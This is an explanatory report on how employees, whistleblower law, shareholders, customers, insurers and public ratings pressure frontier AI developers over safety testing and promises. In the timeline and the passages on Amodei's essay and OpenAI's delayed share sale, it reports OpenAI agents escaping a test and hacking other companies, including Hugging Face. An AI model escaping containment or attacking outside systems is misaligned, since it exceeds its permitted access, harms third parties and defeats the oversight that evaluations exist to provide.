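California relies partly on whistleblower tips to enforce SB 53, so enforcement depends in part on what employees know and whether they can safely report it. Employees can also press a developer directly by petitioning its leaders, refusing certain work or resigning publicly. They have won some changes within weeks, but mostly ones that required little of the company.

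### Where their power comes from and what limits it

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and those who are unhappy can usually find work at a rival. Safety staff also produce the documents a developer has promised to publish. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in autumn 2026, wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). If several such staff left at once, the company would probably struggle to report on each model as promised.

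Employees also know things that outsiders don't, such as whether testers had 20 days or only two to examine a model. But they often own shares in the company, so a warning that its technology is dangerously powerful can sound like an advertisement. Employees are easier to believe when they give up money to speak out.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is the clearest example. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and that Coxon left after four. He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still had some financial interest in the industry, but his warning criticised OpenAI as well.

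Other employees stay quiet because most don't want to lose the same shares. Confidentiality agreements restrict what they can reveal, and a company can dismiss someone who reveals too much. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A large developer can also replace most individual employees. Someone who resigns loses access to new information, and in AI what they know may be out of date within months.

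### Google and Project Maven

In early 2018 it emerged that Google was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In early June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for some kinds of surveillance.

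The employees got most of what they wanted in about two months. But the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million, and their central request was easy to check, because Google would either renew the contract or not. Safety evaluation is harder to demand because a company has to pay for it again with every model, and most employees can't tell whether the testers did it well.

The protest also changed only Google. The Pentagon found other suppliers, and Google kept its promise only until early 2025.

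Employees tried something similar in 2026, when nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wanted their companies to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported. Anthropic had already refused, and the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk". Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had turned down. Refusing had much worse consequences for a company than it did in 2018, and a letter does nothing to reduce them.

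### OpenAI's exit terms and the Right to Warn letter

In May 2024 several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left. Kelsey Piper of Vox then reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign restrictive agreements, as Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* summarises. The agreements included a non-disparagement term, a promise not to criticise the company. Former employees who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

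Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised within days. About a week after Piper's first report, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the term.

The Right to Warn letter came afterwards, on 4 June. Its 13 signers were current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of them anonymous. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

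- not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away someone's shares
- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body
- to support open criticism by current and former staff
- not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. It had also changed its exit terms before the letter, so the letter did not cause that change. The credit belongs to Piper and to the former employees who let the terms become public, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign and expected to lose his shares.

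The exit terms were probably dropped first because they were embarrassing, could put off recruits, and could be removed without delaying any product. The fourth request was much more demanding because it would let employees decide when to disclose a company's secrets.

Companies can also discourage criticism without a contract. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Changing the exit terms would not fix this. Campaigners have since pressed developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, which would at least let employees see what protections they have.

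### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he argued that the safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure around it. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they believed a rival would go faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

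He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would eventually skip steps in its oversight. His most direct request was for other staff to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

Within days, leaders of the biggest American developers were calling for AI to slow down. The events of that summer make it less likely that one resignation prompted those calls.

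| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 16 July | The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favour outside testing before release |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents escaped a test and hacked other companies |
| 28 July | AI company staff publish a statement on slowing AI development |
| By 30 July | Altman says that the pace of development may have to be controlled |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
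| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress and promises permanent access for outside evaluators |
| By 16 September | Altman says OpenAI will give evaluators the same access |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described the July agreement on outside testing as a break with the industry's habit of reporting on itself. Rubio-Licht noted that the talks on a common standards body also began before the resignation.

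The more than 1,200 signers of the July staff statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Because these leaders signed it themselves, the statement didn't really put pressure on them, but it did give them a public position they could later build on.

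Altman was moving in the same direction. He called the July hack the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and later said that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### What did the resignation change?

The leaders had endorsed both outside testing and slowing down by the end of July, so Coxon can't take credit for either idea. But in September they were willing to go further. In July Amodei had asked for tools that might be used later. On 12 September he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Nolan (2026) reported the commitment the same day in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

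In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for this change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the July hack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do. He doesn't give Coxon's resignation as a reason, but this is only modest evidence that it didn't influence him, because a chief executive has little incentive to say that a resignation forced him to act. However, the essay's three-step plan runs from evaluators inside companies to agreements with authoritarian governments, and Amodei seems unlikely to have worked all of this out in four days.

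The resignation may well have affected the timing. It may also have made Amodei more willing to act alone, since Coxon had just told a huge audience that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. But Anthropic had other reasons to reassure people that month, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and had disclosed security incidents of its own.

OpenAI's promise is even harder to attribute to Coxon. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called Amodei's proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. This looks more like one developer matching another, although both leaders faced the same public alarm.

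Coxon's clearest effect was on public attention. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared his post with earlier ones:

| Who resigned | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million |

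Leike had led a safety team and made a very similar complaint, so neither seniority nor the argument explains the difference. Lichtenberg points to growing hostility towards data centres. In a recent poll, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also suggests chance played a part, because a post that gets attention early can spread much further than an identical one that doesn't. An employee considering resigning in protest controls neither factor, and so can't count on an audience like Coxon's.

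Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty. The White House accord came three weeks after the resignation. Coxon may have contributed to it by making AI safety more urgent for politicians, but the security incidents also made it more urgent, and nobody can separate the two effects.

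Support from people who had stayed at Anthropic also helped, because without it critics could have dismissed Coxon as someone who had spent only four months at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon's account, according to Lichtenberg.

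### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, argued in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that the company finds problems by releasing products and then improves its safeguards. He said this approach guarantees occasional failures, and that those failures grow as the systems become more capable. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described him as part of "a growing chorus" of employees raising alarms.

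According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, a safety staffer who quit OpenAI wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants by using layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster.

OpenAI answered Robinson's essay almost at once, saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving how it monitors its models. An answer that quick describes work already under way, so it isn't evidence that Robinson changed anything. OpenAI had also shelved the launch of a new model that week, before the essay appeared, because the model failed its safety tests.

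His request would also be hard for any company to grant quickly. Google could let a contract lapse and OpenAI could stop enforcing a clause, but planning slowly delays every release. Nuclear operators accepted such delays, but they had inspectors on site and limited competition, and OpenAI has neither.

### Should safety-minded employees leave?

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter telling researchers who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies (Bengio, 2026). He argued that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also didn't expect governments to regulate in time. He rejected the argument that each company must build the most powerful AI first because its rivals would be worse, saying that no company or country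 is ready to build it safely.

Bengio acknowledged that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI, and his letter was partly a recruitment appeal. His argument may still be right, but he is comparing the companies with an alternative he believes in, and some employees may not share his confidence in it.

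The best reason for employees who object to stay is that somebody else will do the job if they leave. Suppose ten people vote on whether to release a model, a release needs eight votes, and three of them object. The release fails with seven votes. If the three resign and the company replaces them with people who don't object, it passes with ten. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses their criticism.

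But the example gives the objectors a real veto. If managers can overrule them, the objectors lose much less by leaving, so it matters a great deal how much authority safety staff actually have. OpenAI's history isn't encouraging. In 2023 it publicly pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling AI much more capable than people. The team got only about 1% to 2%, according to a *New Yorker* report that Tech Brew summarised. Even from inside the company, the team's leaders couldn't get the computing power they had been promised. After they left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team.

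Both sides of the dispute can claim this case. The team had little influence while its leaders stayed, and none after they left.

Employees do sometimes influence their companies. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners used forthcoming laws to persuade their managers, and Briscoe and Safford found that employee groups made mainstream companies more responsive to what other companies had done. In both cases, employees helped outside pressure take effect. An employee may therefore have most influence just after a new law, a rival's promise or an accident has given managers a reason to listen. But these findings don't support staying quiet for years in the hope of such a moment. Coxon described an atmosphere of near-resignation at work, where people accepted the race and focused on making their own part of it as safe as they could.

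Amodei's plan for evaluators could make the choice less stark, because someone employed by an outside evaluator could report incidents from inside a developer without owning its shares. But a developer can withdraw access from evaluators who depend on its permission, so they also need some protection if they report bad news.

### What SB 53 protects

SB 53 gives some employees a legal right to raise concerns. A frontier developer in California may not retaliate against them for a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. The law limits this protection in three ways:

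- **Who can report.** It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.
- **What they can report.** They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
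- **Whom they can tell.** They can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague in a covered job who has the power to investigate or fix the problem.

The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and report to their directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This demanding standard should make a company's lawyers cautious about dismissing someone who has just filed a report.

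SB 53 would have done little for Coxon or Robinson. Coxon worked on training models, which may not count as a covered job, and he alleged no violation. Robinson's job fits better, but he took his complaint to a magazine, and the law doesn't protect disclosures to the press or the public. The Right to Warn signers had asked for that protection when other channels fail. Other California law protects employees more broadly, including researchers outside the safety team, when they report lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 mainly adds protection for reporting a grave danger when no law has been broken.

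How much employees can safely report also depends on how specific their company's safety framework is. If the framework calls for 20 days of testing and managers allow two, a tester could report this as a violation of SB 53. If it calls only for "appropriate" testing, the tester would have to show good reason to believe that two days was inappropriate, or that the model posed a catastrophic danger.

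## Do investors, customers and insurers ask for safety?

Investors, customers and insurers have usually asked AI developers for things other than safety. They should have some influence over how carefully developers test their models, because developers need a great deal of money and these groups can withhold it.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders who file proposals at American companies usually ask for a report. Most votes on these proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority. A losing proposal may still have some effect, since Reid and Toffel found that companies were more likely to disclose their climate plans if shareholders had merely filed a proposal.

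In December 2023, a shareholder proposal about generative AI and misinformation won 21% of the vote at Microsoft, Fortune (2024) reported. Average support for AI proposals at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026).

Some of the latest fall in support probably comes from a different mix of proposals. At both Alphabet and Meta, a request for a report on the data used to train AI won almost the same share of the vote in 2026 as in 2025. At Microsoft, however, a similar request won 36% at an earlier meeting, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, but only 13% in December 2025.

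The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold special shares that carry ten votes each. These shares give them 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. Two analyses, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) and corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*, estimate how the other shareholders voted by assuming that the holders of these shares opposed every shareholder proposal and subtracting their votes. The table also includes official results from Microsoft (2025).

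| Meeting | What the proposal was about | Votes in favour | Estimate without the founders' special shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | Oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Making the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Oversight of the data used to train AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
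| Meta, 2026 | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Effect of AI and data centres on climate targets | 18.4% | No such shares |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Oversight of the data AI uses | 13.4% | No such shares |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Checks on human rights abuses | 26.3% | No such shares |

None of these proposals would have passed even if the founders' votes had not been counted, and similar ones also lost at Amazon and Microsoft. So founders' control doesn't explain why AI proposals fail, though it makes the minority who support them look much smaller.

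The special shares also make a proposal harder to bring back. A company can exclude a repeated proposal if its most recent support was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. The special shares cast about 68% of the votes on Alphabet's 2026 proposals. If all of those votes go against a proposal, it needs about 46% of the remaining votes to reach 15% and about 77% to reach 25%.

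More importantly, no proposal in the table would have a company test its models for dangerous abilities or report incidents, and neither would any other item on Alphabet's and Meta's 2026 ballots. Investors who care about catastrophic risk have therefore had no chance to express that concern on those ballots.

The human rights proposal at Microsoft comes closest, because it concerns severe harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. It asks the company to assess whether customers such as armies are misusing its AI and cloud services. Shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement supporting the proposal, reports that its sponsors now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, almost four times as much as last year's sponsors did. It also says that Microsoft didn't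 find that the Israeli military had stored mass surveillance data on its cloud until a second review, after journalists had exposed the misuse. If that account is right, journalists did more than shareholders to get Microsoft to investigate.

Alphabet may have acted on a proposal before a shareholder vote. It created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025, then cited the committee as a reason to reject the proposal on its audit committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as the only one of ten proposals that may have influenced the company. But Alphabet could have had other reasons for creating the committee, which met once in 2025.

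Shareholders may soon find it harder to get a vote on their proposals. In 2025 Amazon asked staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to let it keep 12 proposals off its ballot, and they agreed that it could exclude five. The SEC stopped reviewing such requests for the 2026 meetings. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals that year, and none of them reached the ballot, according to Glass Lewis. On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the federal rule on when companies must include shareholders' proposals. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's powers. Abolishing it would leave the matter to state law and companies' governing documents.

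### Meetings with companies

Large investors can also talk to managers privately. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a group that scores companies on their social impact, has organised investors and campaigners into a coalition on ethical AI. By November 2025 the coalition included 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2025).

An investor coalition presses technology companies for better policies, governance and disclosure on AI (World Benchmarking Alliance, *Plugging the AI Transparency Gap*, 2025). In a 2024 statement, the investors asked companies to explain how they put their AI principles into practice and to assess AI's effects on human rights (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2024). These requests cover many kinds of harm, but they are much less specific than a request to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

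The coalition's best evidence of influence is the increase in companies with public AI principles. Among 100 digital companies, the number with such principles rose from 14 to 15 between the first two rounds of scoring, then by another 14 after the coalition formed, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour*.

That is a striking change, but the timing makes it hard to tell whether the investors caused it. They began contacting companies in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and many companies would have written AI principles in the following year anyway. A comparison with similar companies that the investors hadn't contacted would help, but the count doesn't include one.

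By September 2023, investors had tried to contact 44 companies, of which 28 responded and 11 ignored them or refused to talk, World Benchmarking Alliance reported. The investors have had less success with their harder request, for human rights assessments. When the Alliance later scored 200 technology companies, it noted a lack of information on these assessments, according to Sustainable Investor. A company can write principles in a few weeks, but an assessment takes longer and may produce embarrassing findings.

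Investors have also made their own promises, including venture capitalists' responsible-AI pledge of 2023. The coalition's influence still depends mainly on whether a company believes its investors would sell their shares or vote against its directors. Alphabet made $132 billion in profit in 2025, so few investors would want to sell their shares because a report was missing.

### Selling shares to the public

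OpenAI and Anthropic were heading for potentially record-breaking share sales in 2026. In September, OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it continued its safety efforts, ABC News reported.

An AI developer that went public would have to describe its main risks to investors, who could sue if it misled them. If OpenAI's prospectus described its safeguards as effective and they then failed, shareholders could bring a claim much like California's. But a listed company also reports its results every quarter, so investors would quickly notice the revenue it lost by delaying a model for a month of testing.

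Pressure from investors may already have led Anthropic to warn of catastrophic risks in its draft prospectus. But such a warning mainly protects the company from its investors, who will find it harder to complain that it hid the danger. The company can give the warning without changing what it does.

OpenAI may have decided to wait because it put safety ahead of money, or because few investors would pay a good price for its shares so soon after its models had hacked Hugging Face. If the second reason is right, investors made OpenAI wait but did not make it test more. Waiting also postpones OpenAI's duty to tell the public about its risks.

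### What customers will pay for

Businesses that build products on a developer's model have a reason to want that model to be safe. For example, a travel agency may have to pay if its chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how much this demand could lead a developer to invest in safety.

In the model, one developer sells access to several competing businesses. The developer first decides how much safety training to give its AI. It then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. A business's cost for each unit it sells is

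cost = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *p*)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* is the penalty for imperfect safety training, including fines and damage to the business's reputation. The business adds *k* of safety training, measured in data, and the developer adds *p*. The developer's data counts for less than the business's own because it fits the business's task less well. With a higher β, the accident rate falls faster as training increases.

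Each business compares the price of more training with the accidents it would prevent. It aims for a total of

*K* = (β × *b* × *A* / λ)^(1/(1+β))

where *A* is how much its profit falls when its costs rise, and λ is the price of a unit of training. If the developer has already supplied some of this total, the business adds only the rest.

Suppose β and λ are both 1 and *b* × *A* is 100, so that *K* is 10. If the developer contributes 4, the business adds 6. If the developer contributes 9, the business adds 1. The final product is equally safe either way, but the business spends less in the second case, so the developer can charge it more. The product becomes safer only if the developer contributes more than 10.

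This gives a developer a reason to invest in safety even if nobody blames it for an accident. But the developer has to bargain with its customers over the savings. If an improvement cost 7 and saved customers 10, but the developer could capture only 5 of that, it wouldn't make the improvement, even though it and its customers would together gain 3. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

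Competition among the businesses has the opposite effect, because a business with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. Each business therefore invests more in safety than it would if they all maximised their joint profit. With β at 1 and moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas imply that two rivals each aim for about 15% more safety training than the joint optimum, and five rivals each aim for about 53% more.

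More competition doesn't necessarily make the products safer, because it also shrinks profits, which gives each business less to protect. In the same example, if the market stays the same size, each business aims for about 17% less safety training when there are five rivals than when there are two.

The model leaves out catastrophic risks, which is its biggest limitation for this topic. It deals with common failures, such as toxic language and unqualified advice, that become less frequent with more training data. It also assumes identical businesses and a single developer, and Tsoy doesn't test it against real companies. A business counts harm to other people only if it has to pay for that harm. If accidents in the example did 100 of damage but the business paid for only a quarter, the business would aim for 5 units of safety training instead of 10.

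Business customers seem to care about failures that affect them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. Slower adoption reduces developers' sales, so it should encourage them to make their models more reliable.

There is much less evidence that customers demand safety evaluations in their contracts. These contracts are usually confidential, so some may include such demands. But three developers supply the models for more than 80% of business uses, according to Trout and colleagues, so a customer that insists on a particular test has few other suppliers to choose from.

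Customers can also discourage safety commitments. Other developers could learn from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that a large customer may punish them for being too careful.

### Why insurers want to know, and why they may not

An insurer can charge a careless company more, as the nuclear industry's insurer does, or refuse to cover it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to do something similar for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human supervision. Their report's many contributors include staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and insurers, and the insurers would gain from a larger market.

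Most insurance for AI agents is currently unintentional. Existing policies for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and general liability often cover losses from AI without mentioning it, which insurers call silent cover. Because insurers haven't priced the risk, careful companies pay no less than careless ones, and insurance gives companies no reason to test.

Some insurers have started excluding AI losses from their policies. An exclusion could make a company more careful, because the company would have to pay for its own accidents. But it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect the company's AI. Trout and colleagues worry that exclusions will leave businesses without support when they most need it, and report that more than 90% of business leaders want insurance designed for this risk.

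Insurers that do offer such cover usually judge the risk from records of past losses, but the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months, so last year's losses are a poor guide to next year's. Trout and colleagues recommend using safety evaluations instead. An insurer could ask for an audit, run its own tests or have people attack the system, then base the price on the results. It could also require regular tests while the policy lasts.

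Lower premiums for companies that test their systems would give them an immediate financial reason to do so. If a $1 million test cut a company's premium by $2 million, even a manager with no interest in safety would want it. But insurance written specifically for AI is still new and inconsistent, and these discounts are mostly recommendations about what insurers should do.

Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent for insurers promoting safety. American insurers founded it in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity, and it developed safety standards for electrical products. But insurers could see the results of bad wiring in their fire claims within a few years. People writing a standard for preventing an AI catastrophe would have no such record to learn from, at least until one had happened.

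Many insurers also seem to overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed it adequately. But in another survey, only one in five businesses had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the underwriters may be less mistaken than this comparison suggests.

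After an incident, an insurer that covers lawsuits against a developer may be less interested in finding out what went wrong, because a written investigation could cost it a lot of money. If an engineer writes that managers cut a test from 20 days to two, people harmed by the model could use that sentence in court. The insurer's lawyers might therefore prefer a spoken briefing, or run the investigation themselves in the hope of keeping its findings confidential. The developer could still fix the fault, but other developers would learn nothing from it.

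Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report on what went wrong before they settle a major claim. This would help insurers as a group, since each could learn from the others' claims. But the insurer that pays for the first embarrassing report bears the legal risk alone, so it may want assurance that its competitors will produce such reports too.

### Harm to people outside the deal

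Investors, customers and insurers have no strong reason to prevent a disaster whose victims are neither shareholders nor customers. Suppose an insurer's policy pays at most $5 billion, and the developer it covers has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage (all figures are invented). The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $50 million. If extra tests would remove the danger, it would make sense for the insurer to demand them if they cost $20 million, but not if they cost $100 million, even though the public would gain 100 times that much.

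Insurers may also exclude the worst cases. Since so many businesses use the same few models, one defect could produce thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures by the companies that supply these models, because they consider such losses uninsurable for now. That may be sensible for an insurer, but those suppliers are the frontier developers, and safety evaluations are supposed to catch their failures.

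Big investors have a better reason to care about AI safety than most insurers or customers. A pension fund might own $10 billion of shares in AI developers and $600 billion of other investments. An AI disaster that cut the value of those other investments by 10% would cost the fund $60 billion, six times the most it could lose on the developers. The fund should want developers to test more, even if that reduced their profits somewhat. But it would have trouble forcing the founders of Alphabet or Meta to agree, and large funds have so far given AI proposals little support.

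Insurance could cover these harms if the law made developers liable for them and required developers to carry enough insurance. Trout and colleagues suggest that the largest risks may need a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, special liability rules and government support. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a financial reason to insist that they test properly. Nuclear operators had a similar reason to watch one another after Three Mile Island. Without a legal requirement, though, the most careless developer would have little reason to join, because it would pay the highest premiums.

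## Do public ratings and bad publicity make developers keep their word?

Investors, customers and insurers rarely check whether AI developers keep their safety promises. Researchers, campaigners and journalists do so more often, grading companies publicly and exposing those that fall short. Their efforts seem to have led some developers to publish documents sooner or in more detail. There is much less evidence that they have made developers test more carefully, and bad grades haven't stopped the leading developers from weakening their promises.

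### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the White House commitments of 2023. It scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed a year later. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

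The 16 companies scored 52% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. If a company kept 24 of the 30 promises but published evidence for only 15, it would score 50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish evidence, and that describing security measures in too much detail could help thieves. So the 17% shows only that outsiders mostly couldn't tell whether companies had protected their weights. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each security question, so the others could probably have said more.

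A high score can mislead too. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them, partly because half of the companies made no such models and got the points anyway. The other eight averaged 84%.

The first seven signers averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. The early signers' extra two months can't explain much of this gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the pledge partly described what those companies were doing anyway. Scores from before July 2023 would help settle this, but the study doesn't include any.

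### How much do safety frameworks promise?

A company can also keep its word by promising very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

A company that adopted the best practice found among the 12 companies on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, including who makes decisions and who audits them, where combining the best practices would earn 75% and the median company scored 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas researchers are still working out how to measure some of AI's risks.

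The 54% figure is useful because a company can't easily call a promise impractical when a rival has already made it. But no company has made all of these promises at once, and doing so might be harder than making each one separately. The standard is also strict, since the other industries have had decades to develop their methods.

Developers of weaker models may face less pressure to catch up. They can argue that their models couldn't cause a catastrophe, and journalists are less likely to read their frameworks. That can't be the whole explanation, because even Anthropic scored 20 percentage points below what a developer would get by following the best practices.

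Vague wording makes many of the promises difficult to check. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Critics had a more specific complaint in 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. Fortune (2025) reported that this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Most of the dates below come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns against the AI race.

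| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google makes the model free for anyone to use and publishes nothing about safety testing |
| 3 April | Google tells a reporter that there is no model card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | Fortune reports the missing card; Google doesn't answer its questions about testing by the UK government |
| 16 April | Google releases a "preview" version with a short model card that doesn't mention outside testers |
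| 28 April | Google adds that outside testers took part, but doesn't name them |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| Late August | 60 British lawmakers accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments |

The lawmakers' letter came too late to have caused either report. Press coverage may have sped up the first, which appeared a week after Fortune's article. But Google had implied that it would publish a card once the model was no longer experimental, and it did. The edit of 28 April, though very small, is better evidence that the questions had an effect, because the timeline shows no new release that day.

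*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that had tested Gemini 2.5.

Google had declined to say this in April, so the letter did get some information out of the company. But Google says the institute received the model only after the March release, so the institute's tests can't have informed the decision to release it.

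PauseAI accuses Google of breaking its promise to explain whether governments had helped to assess the model, and of breaking the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. The second accusation is weaker, because Google said that it had tested the model internally before releasing it, and a late report doesn't show that the tests were late.

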